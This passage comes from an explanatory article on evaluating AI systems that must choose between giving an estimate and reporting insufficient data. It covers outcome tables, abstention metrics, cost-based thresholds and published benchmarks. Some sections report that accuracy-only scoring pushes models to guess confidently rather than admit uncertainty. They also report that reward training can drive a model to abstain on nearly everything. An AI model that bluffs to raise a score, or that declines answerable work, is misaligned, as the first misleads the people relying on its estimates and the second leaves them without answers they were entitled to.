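# Evaluating when AI systems should report that they cannot estimate a system's state

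## The decision to report insufficient data and its possible outcomes

AI monitoring systems read data from a network, a vehicle, a patient or an industrial plant and tell people what condition it is in. Sometimes the data are insufficient to determine the condition, and the system can either give its best guess or report that it cannot tell. Evaluators assess this choice much as doctors assess a diagnostic test. They compare what the system did in each case with what it should have done given the data, and count how often it guessed without enough data and how often it reported insufficient data when it had enough. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) traces one branch of this idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to classify.

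*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) is a software-monitoring test built around pipelines in which several AI components cooperate to update one record, such as a customer's order. The task calls for record A, but one component picks a reference to record B. The reference is valid, so the mistake isn't apparent at first. Some steps later, another component looks up the reference, the pipeline updates record B, and a final check finds that the wrong record has changed. An engineer then needs to know which component made the bad choice. Zhu and Pu generated such runs in pairs, with the same task and the same final failure but the bad choice in different components. The full logs of the two runs differ, but they become identical, byte for byte, when the field that records each component's choice is blanked out. A system that reads only one of the blanked logs therefore has no basis for naming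 one component rather than the other.

The *state* of a system means the facts about it that someone needs to know now, such as a position, the location of a fault, or whether a service is running. An *estimate* is the value or description of the state that the AI system reports. *Abstention* means reporting that the data are insufficient instead of giving an estimate. *Insufficient data* are observations that fit two or more states that call for different actions. Whether data are sufficient therefore depends on the question. The blanked-out log would be sufficient if the engineer would restart the whole pipeline whichever component had failed, or if someone only asked whether the update failed.

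No observation rules out every alternative, because any gauge may be stuck. In practice, a state still fits the data if it remains likely enough to matter. The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong estimate would do.

### Why data fall short

The needed observation is often missing, for example because a sensor failed or nobody recorded the relevant field. Written records have the same gaps. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested language models on questions that doctors had written from patients' referrals without seeing the radiologists' reports. For 154 of the 614 questions, the report did not contain an answer.

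Data can also be available but out of date. A position fix from ten minutes ago is fine for a parked lorry but nearly useless for a moving one, so the age of a reading matters only relative to how fast the state can change. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) include questions involving outdated information in AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether language models decline to answer when they should.

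Other data are current and have no missing values, but are ambiguous. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that must say which country Ali lives in and has only the sentence "Ali lives in Paris". This could mean Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille resolves the ambiguity. Sources that contradict each other leave the same kind of doubt, although *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) treats conflict as a separate category from missing evidence. Both count as insufficient data under the definition above, but an operator would still want to know which one occurred, because two sensors that disagree need a different repair from one that has stopped working.

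Sometimes the data would be enough for a person or another system but are unlike anything this system was built on. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes a self-driving car that was trained on the roads of San Francisco and encounters snow in Boston. It also describes a program that reads handwritten postcodes and can only assign scores to the ten digits. Even if a squashed bug covers the page, the program must divide its scores among the digits, because the scores have to sum to one. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish this problem, which they call novelty, from ambiguity. An ambiguous input lies near the boundary between two classes, whereas a novel one lies far from the training data and may sit deep inside one class with a high score, in which case a check for ambiguous inputs will miss it. One medical system they cite therefore uses a separate detector to withhold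 predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

### What counts as an abstention

Abstaining is different from refusing a harmful request. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by their reasons. A model that refuses for safety may be able to comply, whereas a model that abstains lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. For example, a plant's AI assistant might refuse to explain how to disable a pressure alarm even though it has the procedure on file. If someone asks whether a valve is open and the valve's sensor is dead, the assistant should abstain, though it could answer if the sensor worked.

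Researchers differ on whether abstention includes safety refusals as well as reports of insufficient data. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on language models, includes both, while *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety refusals out. A good abstention score on tests with harmful requests is therefore not evidence that a system will report insufficient data when its sensors are dead.

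Many real outputs fall somewhere between an estimate and an abstention. *MARO* (2026) compared systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. One system never plainly refused an unanswerable question, but usually acknowledged the gap and then supplied related information. Another refused all ten unanswerable questions in a run, along with 18 of the 90 answerable ones. The first system looks careful if its hedges count as abstentions and reckless if they count as answers. Automatic grading did not resolve this. An AI judge matched human verdicts on whether a system had refused in only 45 of 80 unanswerable cases, compared with 67 for a set of fixed rules.

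In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions about the game *Minecraft*, the abstention rate also depended on whether replies that deny the question's premise counted as abstentions. With one round of document retrieval, the average rate on unanswerable questions was 56.4% if they did not count and 70.2% if they did. The test's format also affects how often models abstain. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed correct options from multiple-choice questions and counted how often models picked one of the remaining options. Listing a "none" option made all eleven models do this less often, but it also made ten of them abstain more on questions that still had a correct option.

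A monitoring system can avoid much of this by using structured output. Zhu and Pu required a field stating whether the evidence was sufficient, and accepted an abstention only if the fields for the fault's location were empty. Replies that broke the format counted toward the total but received no credit.

### The outcome table

If every output is classed as an estimate or an abstention, each case has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the system abstained and whether the data were sufficient. A "positive" is an abstention, and the condition to detect is insufficient data. The counts below are for a hypothetical system that must locate faults in 1,000 cases, 200 of which have insufficient data.

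| | Data insufficient (200) | Data sufficient (800) |
|---|---|---|
| System abstains | 150 correct abstentions (true positives) | 80 unnecessary abstentions (false positives) |
| System gives an estimate | 50 unsupported estimates (false negatives) | 720 supported estimates (true negatives) |

The labels "positive" and "negative" are only a convention, and some authors reverse them. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) counts a correct abstention as a true negative, and *DeclineCraft* also treats an attempted answer as the positive.

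The table does not show whether the estimates were right. If 36 of the 720 supported estimates (5%) are wrong, the system may have misread good data, or the data may have pointed clearly to the wrong state. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a document can be sufficient for answering a question even though the answer in it is false. Sufficient data narrow the possibilities to one state, which is usually but not always the true one.

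Unsupported estimates can be right by luck. A system that reads the two identical logs and names the same component both times, one of the two real culprits, will be right exactly once. Suppose luck of this kind makes 25 of the 50 unsupported estimates right and leaves 25 wrong. The lower row of the table then splits into four cells:

| | Data insufficient | Data sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate is right | 25 | 684 |
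| Estimate is wrong | 25 | 36 |

Researchers disagree on how to handle the 25 answers that were correct by luck. Zhu and Pu count a single answer on an ambiguous log as unsupported even if it matches the hidden truth. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also counts any answer as unsupported when the question's documents contain a planted false answer, but it reports separately the cases where the model gave the true answer despite the planted one. The table in the survey by Wen and colleagues has no separate category for lucky answers, because it defines every answer to a question that calls for abstention as incorrect.

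Such answers are arguably not all luck. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 were right in 35 to 62% of cases where the documents were insufficient, and many correct answers remained after they removed the questions a model could answer with no documents. Some of those answers probably combined a partial clue in the documents with general knowledge. Whether they were unsupported depends on whether the model's own knowledge counts as part of the data. It might count for a question about a film director, but for the present position of a valve, general knowledge offers at most a guess about where valves of that kind are usually set.

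### Rates, and two systems that defeat them

Five rates summarise the outcome table. The last two columns show their values for a system that always abstains and for one that never does, on the same 1,000 cases.

| Rate | Definition | Example system | Always abstains | Never abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of insufficient cases on which the system abstains | 150/200 = 75% | 100% | 0% |
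| Unsupported-estimate rate | share of insufficient cases on which it gives an estimate | 50/200 = 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Unnecessary-abstention rate | share of sufficient cases on which it abstains | 80/800 = 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Precision | share of abstentions for which the data are insufficient | 150/230 = 65% | 20% | undefined |
| Coverage | share of all cases in which it gives an estimate | 770/1,000 = 77% | 0% | 100% |

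A system can achieve perfect recall by always abstaining, which makes it useless, or full coverage with no unnecessary abstentions by never abstaining. For this reason, *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports coverage as a diagnostic rather than a goal.

Accuracy on the answered cases alone is just as easy to inflate, and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) objects that it ignores the coverage lost to abstentions. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, shows how large this loss can be. A detector flagged questions as lacking necessary context. When the model answered only the rest, its accuracy rose from 58% to 86%, but it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions left accuracy at 58%, so the detector chose which questions to skip better than chance.

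Combining everything into one score again hides the choice between answering unanswerable questions and declining answerable ones. The usual score for the radiology questions gives 1 for a correct abstention, 0 for a wrong decision about whether to answer, and otherwise the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference. Sinha and McDonald ran 13 models without example questions in the prompt, and 11 of them scored between 0.669 and 0.738. Those 11 models answered between 12 and 26% of the unanswerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.717 and LLaMA 4 Maverick scored 0.710, but Sonnet answered 12% of the unanswerable questions and declined 13% of the answerable ones, while Maverick answered 23% and declined 6%. A hospital choosing between them would be choosing which kind of mistake to accept more of, and the scores alone would not show that.

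### When insufficient data are rare

Recall and the unnecessary-abstention rate each use cases from one column of the table, so they do not depend on how many cases fall in the other. Precision mixes the columns. If *p* is the share of cases with insufficient data, *r* the recall and *u* the unnecessary-abstention rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *u*(1 − *p*)).

If only 20 of the 1,000 cases have insufficient data, and the imaginary system keeps its recall of 75% and its unnecessary-abstention rate of 10%, it abstains correctly 15 times and unnecessarily 98 times. Precision falls from 65% to about 13%. An operator who follows up every abstention will find that the data were adequate about seven times in eight. To restore the old precision, the unnecessary-abstention rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.8%.

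The unweighted share of correct decisions becomes even less useful. The system decides correctly in 897 of these cases, abstaining in 15 and giving a supported estimate in 882. A system that never abstains decides correctly in 980. It scores higher only because the count treats an unsupported estimate and an unnecessary abstention as equally bad, and in monitoring they are rarely equally harmful.

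Test sets usually contain a far larger share of insufficient cases than real operation does. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025), a guide for engineers, suggests starting with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. That is sensible for measuring recall, which needs plenty of insufficient cases, but the precision measured on such a set will not carry over to real operation. On a roughly balanced sample, the *FinExam-10K* detector had a precision of 65%, a recall of 99% and an unnecessary-abstention rate of 53%. Only about a quarter of the questions in the full benchmark depend on missing context, and at that share the formula gives a precision of about 39%.

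*DeclineCraft* has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions and computes its main rates separately within each group, so the split does not affect them. An evaluator can then use these rates to calculate precision for the share of insufficient cases in a particular plant or network. This assumes that insufficient cases in operation are about as easy to recognise as those in the test. If the test used blanked-out fields but the plant's sensors drift slowly, recall may be quite different.

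### Two ways of labelling the truth

So far we have taken the 200 insufficient cases as given. In a real evaluation, researchers have to decide which cases are insufficient, based on either the evidence or the outcome.

Joren and colleagues label each question by whether the accompanying documents support a definite answer. A person or another model can judge this without knowing the true answer. Their best automatic labeller agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Zhu and Pu don't need a judge, because two identical logs with different causes are ambiguous by construction.

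Zong and colleagues judge abstentions by outcome. They ask questions with known answers, and whenever the model abstains, they make it give its best guess anyway. If the guess is wrong, they count the abstention as correct. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly defines the precision of abstention as the share of abstained cases that the model would have got wrong.

These labels can disagree, as in the example of the identical logs. Suppose the bad choice was in either the planning or the memory component, and the system abstains. If forced to guess, it would name planning, which happens to be right. The abstention was correct given the evidence but unnecessary given the outcome. The reverse happens when the log is complete but the system misreads it. The evidence justified an estimate, but abstaining would have prevented an error.

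The difference is large on the 1,000 cases, 200 of which again have insufficient data. Suppose forced guesses would be right in 75 of the 150 correct abstentions and in 60 of the 80 unnecessary ones. Counting these guesses together with the estimates it actually gave, the system would be right in 844 cases and wrong in 156. It abstained on 95 of those 156. For the same outputs, measuring by the outcome gives a recall of 61% instead of 75%, a precision of 41% instead of 65%, and an unnecessary-abstention rate of 16% instead of 10%.

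Outcome labels suit an evaluator who only wants fewer wrong estimates, and they avoid arguments about what the evidence supports. However, the labels differ between models, because a stronger model gets more guesses right and so has fewer cases on which it should abstain. They also treat a lucky guess the same as a sound inference. Evidence labels are the same for every model and indicate whether an operator should collect more data, so they suit monitoring better. But they can be unfair to a weak system, which may be right to abstain on complete data that it cannot interpret. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* addresses this by counting unnecessary abstentions only on questions that the model answers correctly when it has all the evidence.

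Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, keeps both labels and sorts questions into three groups: those the model answers correctly, those it could have answered but gets wrong, and those that have no answer. Distinguishing these groups requires different signals. Across five fairly small models, a classifier built on the model's confidence in its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.64 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.54 to 0.67 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Asking the models directly whether they could answer worked better for some of them, with a best score of 0.88, but reached at most 0.66 on everyday questions with a false premise. A system that abstains whenever its confidence is low may therefore score well on outcome labels and still answer many questions that the data cannot settle. Wagner therefore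 sets separate limits for answers to unanswerable questions and for wrong answers to answerable ones.

### Rates that share a name

The differences in labelling also make terms inconsistent, and "false answer rate" is the least consistent. Under the assumptions already made, it has four different values for the same 1,000 cases, depending on the definition.

| Where the term appears | What it measures | Value in the example |
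|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Pu; Sinha and McDonald | insufficient cases that received an estimate | 50/200 = 25% |
| Wen and colleagues ("false answering rate") | unsupported estimates and wrong supported ones, as a share of these plus correct abstentions | 86/236 = 36% |
| Zong and colleagues, for answers given | estimates given that are wrong | 61/770 = 8% |
| Zong and colleagues, for all questions | all cases that are wrong once the system has to guess | 156/1,000 = 16% |

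Huq and colleagues use the name for answers given where the evidence is missing or contradictory, so their figure also depends on how well a model detects contradictions. The 36% comes from the survey's unusual definition of recall. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) adopts this definition but points out that it also penalises wrong answers on answerable questions. By that definition, the example system's recall is 64%, not 75%.

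"Abstention rate" also has more than one definition. Wen and colleagues define it as the share of all cases on which the system abstains, here 23%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of cases requiring abstention on which the model abstains, here 75%.

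## The cost of a wrong estimate and the threshold for abstaining

The outcome table gives the rate of each kind of mistake, but not how many unnecessary abstentions are worth accepting to avoid one wrong estimate. That depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Once an evaluator has put numbers on these costs, they can calculate how confident a system should be before it gives an estimate.

### Chow's rule

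Suppose a right estimate earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong estimate loses *L* points, where *L* is the *error penalty*. If the system's best estimate has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. Abstaining earns nothing, so the estimate pays only when that figure is above zero, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

With no penalty for a wrong estimate, the threshold is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. This is called Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to classify.

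For the two identical logs with different faulty components, *p* is 50%, so a system should abstain if the penalty is above 1. If the penalty is lower, perhaps because checking the wrong component takes only a minute, the system should name one of the two components.

The rule is optimal only if *p* is the true probability, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows that probability exactly in practice. Real systems use an estimate, and errors in it cause many of the problems with thresholds.

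### From points to operating costs

Suppose a wrong estimate of a plant's state costs 100, a right estimate costs nothing, and abstaining costs 5 because an engineer has to go and look. If an estimate has probability *p* of being right, giving it costs 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 5 only when *p* is above 95%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the probability of the most likely answer is at most 1 − *c*, where an error costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. Here *c* is 5/100, so the threshold is 95%.

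The matching error penalty is 19, not 100 or 20. Compared with sending an engineer, a right estimate saves 5 and a wrong one loses 95, and 95/5 is 19. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives a general formula that avoids this conversion:

threshold = (*R*<sub>abstain</sub> − *R*<sub>wrong</sub>) / (*R*<sub>right</sub> − *R*<sub>wrong</sub>),

where each *R* is the reward for that outcome. With rewards of −5, −100 and 0 for abstaining, being wrong and being right, it gives 95/100 again.

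The cost of abstaining is easy to underestimate. If the production line stops while the engineer travels, and this adds 15 to the cost, the threshold drops to 80%. The cost can also vary, so a remote pumping station might need a lower threshold than one next to the workshop.

Chow's rule in this simple form also assumes that all wrong estimates cost the same. Suppose that missing a fault costs 100, reporting a fault that isn't there costs 20, and abstaining and calling an engineer costs 5. The system should then report "no fault" only if the chance of a fault is below 5%, report a fault only if it is above 75%, and abstain in between, so it needs two thresholds. The 2018 paper describes a family of methods that find such a pair by minimising total cost on real data.

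### Two systems on the same cases

System A handles 1,000 cases. It gets 600 right, gets 50 wrong and abstains on 350. System B handles the same number without abstaining and gets 750 right and 250 wrong. If a right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts *L* points and an abstention scores 0, System A scores 600 − 50*L* and System B scores 750 − 250*L*.

| Error penalty | Threshold | Score of A | Score of B |
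|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 | 750 |
| 1 | 50% | 550 | 500 |
| 3 | 75% | 450 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 150 | −1,500 |

B scores higher than A when there is no penalty for wrong estimates, and A scores higher once the penalty exceeds 0.75. B gives 350 more estimates than A, adding 150 right answers and 200 wrong ones. These extra estimates are right 43% of the time, which equals the threshold for abstaining at a penalty of 0.75.

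Always abstaining scores 0, and a system scores higher only if the share of its estimates that are right exceeds the threshold. A's estimates are right 92% of the time, so A is worth using up to a penalty of 12, but the penalty in the plant above is 19. There, A's 50 errors and 350 call-outs would cost 6,750 and B would cost 25,000, while sending an engineer to all 1,000 cases would cost 5,000. A might become useful if it abstained more, provided that it is less confident in its wrong estimates.

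### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, gives wrong answers a penalty of zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that abstaining is never the best policy under such a score. Whatever the system believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Giving that answer scores more than zero on average, whereas abstaining scores zero.

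Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, as an example. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point, deducting more than about 0.08 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. Kalai and colleagues also examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by such scores, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

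### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Adding a penalty when marking the answers corrects the ranking, but the model isn't told about the penalty when it answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open-rubric* questions, which state how errors and abstentions will be scored. A prompt might explain that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. In their own tests they used an equivalent version in which a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the number of points a wrong answer loses in the first version. If abstaining earns 0.75, the model should guess only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

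If the evaluator doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, a model's score depends partly on whether its usual level of caution suits that penalty. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), argues that no model can then be best at every penalty unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at all of them by adjusting how often it abstains. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that there was no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

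The paper acknowledges that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so an open-rubric test differs from normal use. This difference matters less for monitoring, because an operator can write the threshold into the system's standing instructions. But a stated penalty is useful only if the model acts on it, and several experiments suggest that many models don't.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told a range of models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, that wrong answers would carry penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models abstained hardly more often when the penalty was higher. Zong and colleagues offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering is the better choice only when the chance of being right is above 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 moves that threshold to 99.4%, yet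 about 42% of the answers the model gave were wrong in both conditions. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had more effect. Abstaining then always scores higher than answering, but the model still gave some answers, and 28.5% of them were wrong.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. Even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. Larger models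 may do better, since the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can have ordinary code, rather than the model, decide whether to abstain. The model supplies an estimate and a confidence, and the code abstains if the confidence is below *L*/(1 + *L*). Wang and colleagues tested this with ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, at penalties of 10 and above. All ten scored better than when they made the decision themselves, but still scored below the zero they would have received by always abstaining. Their stated confidence was evidently too high for the threshold to work as intended.

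Recalibration can correct this by comparing past confidence with past results, but the correction may not carry over to new kinds of cases. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, adjusted a model's confidence using 500 questions from TriviaQA. The filtered answers scored better than always abstaining on other TriviaQA questions, but worse on questions from a different set, NQ-Open. A separately trained answer checker did better on both sets but still scored below zero on NQ-Open. Moon found a similar loss when moving a calibrated threshold from one question set to another. A plant would therefore need to calibrate on its own cases and recalibrate after changing its equipment.

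Developers can instead use the penalty as a reward during training, but this may make a model abstain too often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model that starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average. Training lowers its probability of answering. As that probability approaches zero, the training signal that could raise it again shrinks, and so does the effect of the term meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The model drifts towards answering nothing instead of learning which questions to skip.

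### Measures that do not fix a penalty

Evaluators often do not know how people will use a system, so they cannot choose a penalty. They can instead use the system's confidence in each case.

#### Risk-coverage curves

To draw a *risk-coverage curve*, the evaluator sorts the cases from most to least confident and supposes that the system answers only the first, then the first two, and so on. The curve plots the selective risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of cases answered. A smaller area under the curve is better. For example, if four cases in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right, the selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the area, taken as their average, is 0.146. If the wrong answer had been the least confident, the area would have been 0.0625.

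*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve as the expected error rate when the target coverage is picked at random. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) shows that the area can also be written as a weighted count of errors, where each error has weight −ln(1 − *G*) and *G* is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error made with more confidence than 99% of cases has a weight of 4.6, while an error at median confidence has a weight of 0.7.

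Operators choose coverage according to how many call-outs they can handle. If they can handle 50 per 1,000 cases, they need the error rate at 95% coverage, and the rest of the curve is of little use to them. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the confidence figures, not their values. A system whose figures all lie between 96% and 99% can therefore have the same area as one whose figures lie between 50% and 60%, although a 95% threshold would accept every estimate from the first and none from the second.

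Overall accuracy also affects the area. Some researchers subtract the smallest area possible at that accuracy to try to measure ordering alone. According to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), the result still varies with accuracy. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, or Don't Predict*, add that two systems with the same area can abstain in very different circumstances. They also object that the area cannot be split into contributions from single predictions, but this objection is weaker because the weighted form above splits it that way.

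#### Proper scoring rules

A *proper scoring rule* grades the stated confidence itself, in such a way that a system does best on average by stating the true probability. The Brier score is a common example. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right estimate as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If estimates are right with probability *q* and the system states *s*, the expected score is

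(*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *s* equals *q*. A system that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 if it says 70% and about 0.27 if it says 95%.

The penalised score is closely linked to Chow's rule. Moon notes that this score at a single threshold is the building block of proper scoring rules. Suppose the points are rescaled so that a right estimate earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, where *t* is the threshold, and the system gives an estimate whenever its confidence exceeds *t*. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then (accuracy − Brier score)/2, with accuracy measured as if it answered everything.

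The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally, including those a particular operator will never use. For example, a system might report 96% confidence in a group of cases where its estimates are right 80% of the time, and 24% in another group where they are right 40% of the time. Each error adds 0.0256 to the score. With the plant's 95% threshold, however, the system gives estimates in the first group, which cost 20 on average when sending an engineer would have cost 5. In the second group it sends an engineer, which would still be the right decision if it had correctly reported 40%.

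Terven and colleagues point out that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell right estimates from wrong ones, so a better score does not necessarily mean better calibration. The score also does not measure whether a system uses its confidence when deciding to abstain, and Wang and colleagues found that models mostly did not use theirs this way.

### The AA-Omniscience net score and hallucination rate

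The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a ranking that does fix a penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 factual questions and the main score, then called the Omniscience Index and now the net score. If *c* answers are correct, *i* incorrect and *p* partially correct, and the model abstains on *a* questions,

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

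This is Chow's setting with a penalty of 1, which Jackson and colleagues chose to match the reward for a right answer. Guessing is therefore worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that always abstained would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models first tested. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, though every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

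They also report a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including abstentions. A system with 95% right, 4% wrong and 1% abstentions has a hallucination rate of 80%, although only about 4% of its estimates are wrong. A system with 5% right, 15% wrong and 80% abstentions has a rate of about 16%, but three quarters of its estimates are wrong. Their net scores, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, are 91 and −10.

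The model with the best net score can still have a high hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has a net score of 67 and gets 79% right, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate indicates what a system does when it doesn't know the answer, but someone choosing a monitor would also need to know how often that happens.

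### One score, a sweep or separate figures

Evaluators disagree about how much of this to combine into one score. Those who favor a single score argue that people will rank systems no matter what evaluators publish. Kalai and colleagues argue that extra hallucination tests have little influence while the main rankings still reward guessing, so the main score has to include the penalty. A single score with a penalty of 1, such as the net score, includes it and is easy to understand.

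Ravikumar objects that no one penalty suits medicine, law and creative writing, and recommends publishing results over a whole range of penalties so that readers can look up the one that suits their field. The rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention reduce to one threshold, so varying that threshold from 0 to 1 covers every case in which all errors are equally bad. The penalty can change the ranking considerably, as Ravikumar found by rescoring published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. With a penalty of 1, o1-preview came first and Claude 3 Sonnet fourth. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet came first, having attempted only a quarter of the questions, and o1-preview fell to fifth. All eight models scored below zero at both penalties. Rescoring old answers does not show how a model would adapt to a stated penalty, so Kalai and colleagues ask the questions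 again at each penalty. Publishing a range of results also leaves developers free to quote the penalty at which their model does best.

Moon argues for reporting separately how often a model abstains, whether its decisions to abstain change with the threshold, and which questions it answers, because a poor score can come from a lack of knowledge or from poor decisions about when to answer. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 model versions scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. The OLMo 3 versions abstained on 48 to 70% of questions, and the Tulu 3 versions on only 5 to 6%.

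Ravikumar also wants the abstention rate and a proper scoring rule reported beside the main score, but warns that calibration figures based only on the answers given are hard to compare, because a model that answers only when it is sure can look better calibrated for that reason alone. Calibration also cannot replace a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, yet in many applications it would be better to withhold its answers.

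An operator who knows the costs can choose between two systems using a single score at the right penalty. The separate figures are more useful for fixing a system, since one that answers too freely may only need a stricter threshold, while one that cannot interpret its data needs better data or a better model. The case for a sweep over penalties is stronger for a public benchmark, because its developers do not know their readers' costs.

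### When a higher threshold does not reduce error

Raising the threshold should leave fewer but more accurate estimates. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that accuracy on the answered cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the confidence scale has no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a range of confidence levels in which estimates are more accurate on average than those above the range.

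Raising the confidence threshold from *a* to *b* lowers accuracy only if the estimates it removes were more accurate than the ones that remain. This is because the accuracy of all estimates above *a* is a weighted average of the accuracy of those between *a* and *b* and the accuracy of those above *b*. Suppose a system gives 400 estimates with confidence between 70% and 90%, of which 360 are right, and 600 with higher confidence, of which 480 are right. Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% lowers accuracy from 84% to 80%.

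Raising the threshold helps if a system's more confident estimates are more often correct, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. For example, it still helps when a system overstates its confidence by the same amount everywhere, although a threshold of 95% will let through more errors than the operator intended. A system that ranks its estimates well may still answer too few cases to be useful. Doku tested a program that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, and accuracy rose steadily with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy reached 93%, but the program handled only 3% of the stays.

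Inversions can come from a badly built confidence score. In Doku's advertising data, sessions that a hand-tuned score rated low confidence led to more purchases than those it rated medium. A score fitted to the same data removed the inversion. Other inversions arise because the score measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. Doku distinguishes cases with too few past observations from cases where conditions have changed since those observations, and tested both with film ratings, using the number of earlier ratings as the confidence score.

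For new users, the typical prediction error fell steadily, from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points, as the system abstained on up to 25% of cases. When Doku trained the system on early ratings and tested it on later ones, abstaining on the least certain 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than never abstaining. Many old ratings made the system confident about tastes that had since changed. A monitor with years of readings from a pump could be overconfident for the same reason after someone replaces the impeller.

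Doku got better results by training five copies of the model from different random starting points and abstaining where their estimates differed most. On the later ratings, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 at 25% abstention, with one small rise in between. These differences still don't directly measure change, because five models trained on the same outdated readings can all estimate the same wrong state.

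## How false confidence differs from ordinary error

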